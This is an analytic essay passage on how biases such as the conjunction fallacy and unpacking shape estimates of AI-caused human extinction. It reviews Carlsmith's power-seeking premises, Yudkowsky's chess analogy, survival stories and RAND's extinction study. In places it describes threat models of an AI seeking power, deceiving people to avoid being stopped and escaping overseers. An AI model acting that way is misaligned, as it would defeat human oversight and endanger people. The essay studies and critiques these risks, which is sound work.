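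Training helps if people can see that one statement includes the other. Only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the mistake when they rated the two statements about Linda. But 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked the two wrongly when the statements appeared in a list of eight. The mistake is even harder to avoid for someone reading a scenario in a newspaper, because the broader claim usually isn't there to compare it with.

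The forecasters in Istanbul also saw only one statement each. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that none of them could therefore have read the suspension of relations as "suspension without an invasion". Yudkowsky, who later argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, used the result to warn about futurists who add many details to their predictions.

Each forecaster saw only one statement, so no individual contradicted himself. Tversky and Kahneman therefore call this result a conjunction error, and reserve "fallacy" for errors made by people who compare the two statements directly. The forecasters who read about Poland may have given too high an estimate because the story was good, or the others may have given too low an estimate because, without a possible cause in front of them, they failed to think of a crisis that could end relations. The two averages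 cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which one was wrong. The same uncertainty arises when a scenario makes someone more worried about AI.

### Imagining an event

A story can affect people even if they only imagine it themselves. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) ran an experiment with 97 students, reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, some students imagined Gerald Ford winning and others imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Imagining an outcome led them to judge it more likely, even though they had learned nothing new about the voters.

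Earlier researchers had asked people to explain how an event might come about, and thought that explaining it made it seem more likely by creating causal connections. Carroll suggested that the event might simply have become easier to imagine, and that people take this ease as a sign of probability. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter also found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

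Trying to imagine an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. Psychologists at Arizona State University tested this with an invented disease. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made catching the disease seem less likely.

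Some extinction scenarios are much easier to picture than others. Most people have seen nuclear explosions and killer robots on a screen, but few could picture an AI taking over supply chains or designing a virus. A campaigner who asks an audience to imagine human extinction might therefore raise their estimates of its probability with a scenario that is easy to picture and lower them with one that is hard to picture, even if specialists thought the second more plausible.

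### The missing branches of a fault tree

Engineers use fault trees to list the ways a system could fail. The trunk is the failure, the main branches are types of cause, and smaller branches divide these further. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how the shape of such a tree affects people's estimates.

Fischhoff and colleagues used the example of a car that won't start. Students and experienced mechanics looked at a tree of possible causes, such as faults in the battery or the fuel system, and divided a number of failures among its branches. Some people saw a tree with three major branches missing. If they had noticed, they would have moved all the failures belonging to those branches to "other problems". The mechanics assigned that category only about half as many failures as they should have. The students also largely failed to account for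 the missing branches. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a cause into two branches made it seem more important, while the amount of detail given for each branch made little difference.

Somebody who asks how AI could possibly kill everyone may be working from a tree with most of its branches missing. If the two or three ways they can think of all seem absurd, the experiment suggests that they will assign too little probability to "other". That would be a particular problem with superintelligence, which by definition could think of methods that people have not. Omitting branches can also raise estimates. A person who has spent years listing ways for AI to cause a catastrophe may never have listed the ways in which engineers, governments or luck could prevent one.

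Extra detail within a branch had little effect on the mechanics' estimates, which is surprising given the results from Istanbul. The two findings need not conflict, because the mechanics were dividing up failures that had already happened, while the forecasters were judging whether something would happen at all. If the mechanics' result holds more widely, describing three routes to extinction in a sentence each might affect an audience more than thirty pages about one of them.

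### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, tried to explain such results with a single model, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some support, written *s*, which is a number of zero or more for the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If A and B are the only possibilities, then the judged probability of A against B is

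P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a listener gives "AI kills everyone this century" a support of 5 and "humanity survives" a support of 95. The listener's estimate of extinction is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. A speaker then replaces the general claim with a list of ways it could happen: an engineered disease, a nuclear war and any other route. Psychologists call this unpacking. The listener gives the three items support of 3, 3 and 2. The total is 8, so the estimate rises to 8 / (8 + 95), or 7.8%. The list covers exactly what the general claim covered, but the support rose because the listener had forgotten one of the routes, or because hearing it named made it more prominent.

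Unpacking the alternative, survival, lowers the estimate of extinction. If the speaker had instead listed ways people might stop a dangerous AI, the support for survival might have risen from 95 to 120. The listener's estimate would then have fallen from 5% to 5 / (5 + 120), or 4%. The critics who describe checkpoints at which people could intervene are, in effect, unpacking survival.

In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai describe how Rottenstreich and Tversky tested the theory with a question about a criminal trial. Some people estimated the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, while others estimated the probability of either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury. The two probabilities are the same, but the second group gave a higher median estimate, presumably because some of the first group had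 forgotten about hung juries.

The effect also appears in people with relevant experience. In an experiment with 32 men who had planned searches for missing people, some first considered five ways the missing person could have left the search area. They thought it more likely that the person had left than did men who first considered ways the person could still be inside. In a real search, that difference could change where rescuers look.

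### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Under the formula, the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes add up to 100%, as they should. With three or more outcomes, the total can exceed 100% if people judge each one against a vague "everything else". Suppose an election has three possible winners, each with a support of 40 when named. The other two should together have a support of 80, but people who lump them together as "someone else" may give them only 60. Each candidate's probability is then 40 / (40 + 60), or 40%, and the three add up to 120%.

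In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. The more branches they considered, the more possibilities they found believable, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The exercises affected "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their openness to new possibilities made them more easily swayed by a series of plausible stories.

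Scenario exercises are popular with planners because they make people consider futures they would otherwise ignore. Tetlock's results suggest that planners also need to check afterwards that the probabilities add up to 100%. An expert who gives 50%, 40% and 40% to three mutually exclusive futures has a total of 130%, and has to scale them down to about 38%, 31% and 31%. Someone who reads only a scenario in which AI kills everyone never makes this check, because they have no other probabilities to add.

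In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe conditions in which people's probabilities for a full set of outcomes add up to less than 100%, rather than more. They think the direction of the error depends on which supporting evidence people call to mind.

### When detail lowers the estimate

Unpacking an event, which means describing it by listing examples, can lower the probability people assign to it. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that typical examples had no effect on the estimate and untypical ones lowered it. People thought death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease was less probable than death from a disease, though the two descriptions mean the same thing. Support theory originally implied that unpacking could raise an estimate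 or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports an earlier experiment in which 162 British and American students estimated probabilities. One question described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hates tarantulas or some other types of pets, or horses or some other types of pets. Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56% with no example, 57% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 45% with an untypical one such as horses.

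Hadjichristidis and colleagues also had some students memorise a list of words that included "horses" before they answered the question without examples. Their estimates stayed at 55%. The weak example lowered the estimate only when it was part of what people had to judge, not when they merely had it in mind.

This happens because people tend to think about the example instead of the other possibilities they would have considered. Somebody who hears "cirrhosis or any other disease" thinks mostly of cirrhosis, rather than the common fatal diseases they would think of if they heard only "a disease". In the invented calculation about AI, suppose a speaker mentions one far-fetched route with a support of 1, and it replaces whatever had given the general claim its support of 5. The estimate falls from 5% to about 1%, even though the speaker added "or in some other way".

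Adding a weak example to a strong one can make a claim seem less likely. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which it can't be. Their answers looked as if they had averaged the two likelihoods. If people do the same with routes to extinction, a speaker who has one convincing route would be more persuasive presenting it alone than adding three doubtful ones, even though each addition makes it more probable that at least one route leads to extinction.

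People seem to assign a higher probability to a category when the examples listed from it are varied. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones. People thought an Italian businessman was more likely to travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The researchers had matched the cities so that neither list was more typical or more likely in itself. This may be because a varied list reminds people of more of the category. A list of a disease, a war and a famine might likewise remind people of more possibilities than a list of three kinds of virus, though the experiments did not test such a list.

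In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially if people would easily have thought of the details anyway. The detail made the event harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. This fits the oil question in Istanbul, where the obvious cause added less than the surprising one. A scenario writer can therefore make an outcome seem less likely by spelling out what readers had already assumed.

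### From floods to AI

Applying these results to AI requires guessing which route to extinction listeners consider typical. A science fiction fan might think of an army of robots, and a biologist might think of an engineered virus. A scenario about a virus might then lower the science fiction fan's estimate and leave the biologist's unchanged. The experiments do not support a general rule that adding detail makes extinction seem either more or less likely.

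They suggest how people on both sides of the argument could go wrong. A reader who raises their probability of extinction from 5% to 8% because of a gripping scenario has learned nothing about how AI systems behave, unless the scenario contains a route to extinction that they had overlooked and that stands up to examination. A reader of the one-sentence statement of 2023 has to think of the routes themselves. If none comes to mind, they may give extinction a lower probability than their knowledge of weapons, diseases and computers would justify.

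People may also ask for a scenario because they want a claim they can use. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, a minister can do more with a claim about engineered viruses than with a claim about AI in general. People could reasonably prefer the detailed claim for this reason, but they would be wrong to think it more probable.

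The AI Impacts survey is the closest thing to a test of this effect on AI, though it wasn't designed as one. On average, researchers gave a higher probability to disaster from loss of control than to disaster from AI advances of any kind, even though the second includes the first. This matches the pattern of the earthquake and the flood, unless some researchers were estimating how likely disaster would be *if* people lost control.

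Tversky and Kahneman looked into the same possibility in their health survey. They asked a separate group what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and the average answer was 59%. The students who had wrongly ranked the two groups gave a lower average, 45%, for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, so they had not just swapped one question for the other. Tversky and Kahneman think the higher figure still pulled the students' estimates up, and the AI researchers' idea of what would follow a loss of control could have affected their estimates in the same way.

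Support theory may also help explain why the survey question that listed good outcomes alongside bad ones had the lowest average answer, although that question differed from the rest in other ways too.

People with settled views may be hard to persuade with any description. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration hardly changed their estimates in eight weeks of reading and argument. The students who judged Sarah's feelings about pets had no settled view. Members of the public are probably more like the students than the sceptics, because their percentages for extinction seem to be partly made up on the spot.

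A pollster could directly and cheaply test how detail changes the probability people assign. Randomly chosen groups could be given the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, a list of familiar routes to extinction, a list of unfamiliar ones, or a list of ways people might prevent it. The pollster would then ask every group for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction.

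## How much detail a sound argument needs

Even someone who made none of the errors psychologists have found would still need to know what to conclude from a detailed extinction scenario, or from the lack of one. Probability theory settles part of this, and the answer depends on whether the question is about extinction by one particular route or by any route.

### One route or any route

Suppose a writer describes five steps by which AI kills everyone, and each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A sixth step at 50% would halve it. Adding a detail can never raise the chance, though a nearly certain detail would hardly lower it. A reader who finds a long scenario improbable is therefore usually right, even if the writer chose the steps well.

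But the claim that AI will cause human extinction is true if any route leads there, including routes nobody has written down, so it must be at least as probable as the most likely single story. Imagine twenty stories like the first, each describing a process that would kill everyone if nothing else had done so already. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one does. Proving one of the twenty impossible would lower that only to 45%.

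Real routes are not independent. For example, almost every story about a misaligned AI requires somebody to build a very capable system. If all twenty stories share one of their 50% steps, the chance that at least one happens falls to 0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)²⁰), or about 36%. The chance falls further as they share more steps.

| Steps that all twenty stories share | Chance that at least one story happens |
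|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| One | 36% |
| Two | 23% |
| Three | 12% |
| Four | 6% |
| All five | 3% |

Each story has a 3% chance in every row. A long list of ways AI could kill everyone may add little if every story has the same superintelligence, with the same aims, escaping the same overseers, and only the weapon changes. A story about terrorists misusing an obedient AI adds more, because it can come true even if engineers solve misalignment.

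The results also depend on the invented 50% chance for each step. At 20% per step, one story would have a 0.03% chance and twenty independent stories a combined chance of only 0.6%. Counting routes is therefore not enough to show that extinction is likely.

A single story can show that extinction is possible if each of its steps is possible. Some people who ask "how, exactly?" only want to be shown that it could happen, so even an improbable story can satisfy them. Others want a reason to think extinction is likely, and a single story can give them one only if the story itself is likely.

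### When nobody can supply a scenario

Gary Marcus says he has never seen anyone explain well how AI would kill everyone. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such a failure should matter. If "real" means that AI will in fact cause extinction and "failure" means that analysts search for a convincing scenario and find none, then

P(real | failure) = P(failure | real) × P(real) / P(failure).

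Suppose a person puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. She thinks a search for a convincing detailed scenario would fail 60% of the time if the threat were real and 90% of the time if it were not. The second figure is below 100% because people can sometimes write a convincing story about something that will never happen. If the search fails, her estimate should fall to 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 7%, a drop of less than a third.

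Failing to find a detailed extinction scenario is weaker evidence against the threat if a real threat would involve means that analysts cannot foresee. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects that any attempt by AI to gain power would probably involve mechanisms that people today are badly placed to anticipate. If the search would therefore fail 85% of the time even when the threat is real, a failed search lowers the estimated probability of the threat only from 10% to 9.5%.

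With the first set of numbers, a successful search would raise the estimate from 10% to 31%, but with the second, only to 14%. Anyone who says that a missing scenario means almost nothing must therefore also accept that finding a convincing one would be fairly weak evidence.

A few people who spend a weekend looking for a convincing extinction scenario will probably find none, whether or not the threat is real. If specialists in epidemics, war and food supply had searched for years without success, that would be a better reason for doubt.

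### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known answer to people who ask exactly how AI would cause human extinction is an analogy to chess. An amateur playing Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, cannot predict Carlsen's moves but can be almost certain of losing. If the amateur could predict every move, he could play as well as Carlsen. Anyone facing a much stronger opponent should therefore expect not to know the opponent's moves, and not knowing them is no reason for hope.

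The argument works for chess partly because chess, like Go, has fixed rules, and partly because it has a record of results. Chess federations rate players on their past games, and by the usual formula a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. People are confident in Carlsen because of that record. No superintelligence has ever competed against humanity, so there is no similar record from which to calculate the odds.

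Chess players also start with equal forces. If Carlsen began with too few pieces, the amateur would win. People start with the factories, power stations and armies, and a cleverer opponent may or may not overcome that advantage. Carlsmith points out that an AI could outperform the best individual workers and still be weaker than large groups of people with the best tools, including other AI systems. It is hard to judge whether an AI's ability would outweigh people's resources without some idea of how the AI would use that ability.

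Carlsmith discussed this with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith found that stories of AI takeover "get harder to tell" without molecular machines, engineered organisms or unlimited hacking. Soares thought such abilities were easily enough to support the argument. Carlsmith added that methods nobody has thought of yet might be the largest danger, so he accepted part of the chess argument while still asking for examples.

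The chess comparison, like the one with Go, is better evidence that AI could defeat humanity than that AI could drive it extinct, because a player can lose at chess with most of their pieces still on the board.

Critics also object that the argument can excuse any missing mechanism. Someone could claim that superintelligence will make everybody immortal and refuse to say how, on the grounds that we are not clever enough to foresee it. The chess argument avoids this problem only if people use it conditionally: if an opponent is far more capable than we are and has an aim that requires our defeat, we should expect to lose even though we cannot name the moves. The argument provides no evidence for either condition, so it does not answer a doubter who asks for detail about how an AI would acquire such an aim or such an advantage.

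### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith offers a different kind of detail. He divides the argument into premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He doesn't name a company, weapon or sequence of events.

| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand the value of power | 65% |
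| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

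These multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith published the figure in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also reports that his main estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and that low or high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%.

This approach lets people say where they disagree. A reader who gives the fourth premise 30% instead of 65%, because she expects governments to react to smaller accidents, gets a final probability of 2.4%. She and Carlsmith then know to argue about how governments would react to accidents. A vivid scenario would give them many more details to dispute, most of which would have little effect on the final probability.

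Carlsmith had his own doubts about the exercise. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk, including his friends and colleagues, were heavily selected for being worried about it.

### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky once used the conjunction fallacy to warn futurists against piling up details. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* he warns against the opposite mistake of dividing an event into stages, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying until the event looks nearly impossible. His example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump passed the first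 four. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who reason this way make up to three mistakes. The most important is that they fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had already happened. Suppose three stages each look 50% likely today. Multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But if the first stage happened, the forecaster might learn that the world was different from what they had believed, and that the later stages deserved 80% each. The probability of all three would then be 32%. The same could apply to Carlsmith's premises, since if misalignment proves hard to prevent, its consequences may also be hard to contain.

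People may also overlook other ways to reach a stage, or ways to skip it. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which matters more as the list gets longer. If ten stages are each given a probability of 80%, the overall probability is 11%, but at 98% each it is 82%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by adding stages, if readers are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain.

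Carlsmith was aware of these dangers and tried to reduce them. He rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reversed the framing, so that readers estimated the chance that things would go well at each stage. He doubts that this removed all the bias, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. But he points out that guessing the probability of the conclusion directly can hide how many separate things have to happen.

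Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He and Carlsmith used the same number of steps, so the number of steps cannot explain why their estimates differ by more than seventy percentage points. They disagreed about how soon such systems would arrive, how hard alignment would be and what would follow if it failed.

Silver's forecast is also weak evidence against the method. Yudkowsky chose it after it had begun to look bad, events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and the markets had months of news that Silver lacked. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters divided questions into stages all the time. Another reader asked whether the fallacy was using stages at all or only making the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. The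 second reading is much easier to defend, because multiplication gives the correct answer when the conditional probabilities are right and the list includes every route.

The direction of any bias depends on which outcome a person divides into steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for asking how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe instead of how likely they are to reach a state in which catastrophe has become very improbable. If reaching that state requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of success is 33%. A forecaster can check for bias by estimating the chances of both catastrophe and safety in this way. If catastrophe comes out at 5% and safety at 33%, 62% is unaccounted for. Some of that could be the chance that people survive but remain in danger, and some may be bias in one or both estimates.

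### Stories in which humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask people who expect humanity to survive for a scenario in which it does. They start from two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects survival must reject at least one of them.

They find four main ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aimed to do so. They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but humanity survives as long as one slice stops the danger.

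Each story about how humanity survives AI has difficulties. So much money and talent is going into AI that a scientific barrier is less likely to stop its progress. A ban requires the whole world to agree, although every country would gain by breaking it. A powerful AI may come into conflict with people over resources or over their plans to control it. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for as long as dangerous systems exist.

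The probability of destruction is then the chance that all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% each, it is one in ten thousand, and at 10% each, it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% for every story is too optimistic and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance of working must give the last two a combined chance of at least 75%, if the first two fail, to keep the risk at or below 5%.

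These figures are hard to compare with other estimates because they cover a few thousand years and count as destruction not only extinction but also a drastic fall in population or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The long period matters a great deal for oversight, since a danger of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10% over a century but 63% over a thousand years. A doubter thinking about the next fifty years could accept much of the argument without greatly raising her estimate for that period.

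The calculation also multiplies the probabilities of four failures, so it is open to Yudkowsky's objection. Treating the 50% guesses as independent will make destruction look too unlikely if the failure of one safeguard shows that the others are weaker than people thought. The calculation will also overstate the risk if it leaves out other ways to survive.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want to put the burden of proof on doubters, who would have to explain how humanity survives instead of only finding fault with stories of its destruction. This corrects an imbalance, because doubters often treat survival as needing no explanation, and Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the case against worrying about existential risk from AI. But doubters need to explain survival only if there is some reason to believe the second premise, that very powerful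 AI would otherwise destroy people. Nobody has to explain how humanity will survive refrigerators, for example, because there is no reason to think refrigerators would destroy it. Those who believe the premise about AI still have to provide such a reason.

The four stories are also no more detailed than the argument they are meant to rebut. "Its goals prevent it" describes a general mechanism but doesn't explain how engineers would give an AI such goals. If that is enough detail for an account of survival, it should be enough for an account of extinction. Extinction by any route is at least as likely as extinction by one particular route, and the same holds for survival, so a doubter can expect humanity to survive without being confident in any single story about how.

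Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks the four stories protect against only some of the danger. Vredenburgh draws on *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), in which Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive takeover with an accumulation of smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Vredenburgh compares the second kind to a financial crisis, which no bank plans and which becomes possible as banks gradually lose their ability to absorb losses. A scientific barrier that kept AI from becoming extremely powerful would not prevent such a collapse, because many ordinary systems could do the damage together. People who demand one clear chain of events may overlook this risk, since no single step looks fatal.

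### Uncertainty and the demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the search for scenarios on both sides. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), The Free Press's reprint of his March 27 essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels foresaw their effects, and that nobody can foresee AI's. He therefore recommends a radical agnosticism in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He thinks the longer people argue about such futures, the more pessimistic they become, because destruction is easier to describe than how a society holds together.

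Scott Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He reads Cowen as inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen", and considers three ways to justify that inference.

One argument is that new things rarely wipe out humanity. Alexander answers that this depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Anyone who relies on one comparison has to argue for it over the other.

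Another mistake is to give extinction a small share of the probability because it is only one of many possible futures. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. A person could list a hundred things the aliens might want, but this would not reduce the chance that they kill everyone to 1%, because the items are not equally likely. Cowen's remark about specific scenarios can lead to the same mistake. Each of the twenty stories at the beginning of this section is pretty unlikely, but the chance that at least one of them happens can still be 47%.

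The last is to treat an unproven danger as having zero probability. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's criticism is convincing about probability, but his own rule of assigning 50% under total uncertainty is no more reliable. Three mutually exclusive outcomes cannot each have a 50% chance, however little anyone knows about them. In the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a commenter suggested that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That seems a better account of what agnosticism requires, and it would change the estimates of both Yudkowsky and Cowen.

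Alexander's summary also leaves out part of Cowen's case. Cowen calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility and has funded some work on alignment. His conclusion is mainly about what to do. He expects great upheaval whether or not America goes ahead with AI, sees no prospect of international cooperation, and would rather have the benefits than leave the lead to China. Someone who thinks he puts the risk much too low would still have to answer that argument.

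That May, Cowen made a more specific demand on the EconTalk podcast (announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, 2023). He said that people who worry about epidemics or climate change have models that others can inspect and test against data. For extinction from AI, he complained, "there isn't a single model done" (excerpted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*). He was asking for rigour more than detail, since a mathematical model states its assumptions exactly but leaves out names and events.

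One reader built a small simulation in which alignment improved at first, then collapsed once AI became better at deception than people were at oversight. The reader said this was not real evidence, and Cowen agreed. Another reader objected that so much is unknown that any model would give a false impression of knowledge.

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* answers the challenge with a standard market model. Each consumer starts with some goods and trades to get the combination they like best. One consumer is a superintelligent AI, which can choose, before trading starts, to kill all the others and take their goods. The paper proves that killing them is always an optimal choice for the AI. The writer admits that adding this option feels "almost like cheating", and that the model does not address whether an AI could kill everyone. The model is meant to make critics say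 which assumption they reject.

An obvious assumption to reject is that there is a fixed stock of goods and no production. Suppose the AI owns 60 units and people own 40, so that killing them gains it 40. If people would also make goods worth 10 units a year to the AI that it could not get otherwise, sparing them is worth more after four years. A commenter asked for a version of the model that included what people can produce. That version would connect the model to the argument of Richards and colleagues that AI depends on human workers, and its result would depend on how soon machines could replace them. The mathematics helps to show that this timing matters, but it cannot be used to work out the timing.

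Economists may have produced few such models because their methods are poorly suited to the problem. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker noted that the usual economic tools work best for small changes and for risks that people can price, and less well for enormous events whose probabilities are uncertain.

### Who has to supply the detail

Anyone who holds a confident belief about the probability of extinction needs to justify it, but doesn't need a dated scenario to do so. Someone who puts the probability at 90% needs strong reasons to expect each of the main steps, and someone who puts it at one in a million needs strong reasons to think that at least one step will almost certainly fail. A person near the middle has less to prove, but still needs a reason for choosing 10% over 1%. Saying that nobody can know doesn't justify either number.

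Some policies need a more detailed argument than others. The argument for making DNA companies screen their orders has to include a plausible route to extinction that involves engineered disease. A limit on how capable AI systems may become would block many routes at once, so its supporters need less detail about how extinction would happen. But they need more evidence for the early steps, because the limit would cost far more than screening and people would lose the benefits of more capable systems.

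Policymakers also have to decide whether to assess decisions one at a time or together. Vredenburgh points out that this choice changes what follows from the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that they should avoid actions that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If each new AI system carried a one in ten thousand chance of extinction, a regulator might reasonably approve any one of them, but a thousand such approvals would add up to a risk of almost 10%. More detail about a particular system would not settle whether to assess the approvals separately or together.

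Engineers who design safeguards need the most detail, because they have to know what to block. Sienicki and Sienicki's template for a pathway helps them because each transition is a place where a safeguard could work. They need to know which steps many pathways share, not the name of the shipping firm or the year of the war. When the twenty imaginary stories share one step, blocking a single story completely lowers the total risk from 36% to 35%, while halving the chance of the shared step lowers it to 18%.

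## The extinction scenarios on offer and their critics

Three researchers who doubted that AI could kill everyone have made one of the most careful attempts to work out how it might. Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025, and Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

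Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too numerous, too adaptable and too widely spread. One good scenario would refute this, so they tried to write one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

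### What RAND's sceptics found

The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion about each.

| Threat | Main obstacle to killing everyone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | All the world's warheads together could not reach everyone or ruin all the farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
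| Engineered disease | Some communities would isolate themselves, and something would have to reach them too | Likelihood unknown, but the team could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating | Carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, so it would take much stronger greenhouse gases, made in secret | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

Causing human extinction is much harder than causing a catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Anyone trying to kill everybody would therefore have to keep killing survivors after society had collapsed, with nobody left to run the power stations.

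The team concluded from this that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and could keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

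The hypothesis narrowly survived because it includes the word "conclusively", and being unable to rule out a threat does not make it conclusive. The team called deliberate heating a "potential falsification", though people could do that without AI. Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. He opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, which would help whether or not AI was the source of the threat.

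In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory criticised the study for giving no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. It also objected that the team had tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. A commenter replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and suggested that the Observatory first name a strategy the study had missed.

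All three threats RAND examined are attacks, which limits what the study can show. The team found that none could cause extinction by accident, but it did not examine whether humans might die out because machines took over the land and resources that keep people alive.

### Five answers to "who meant to do it?"

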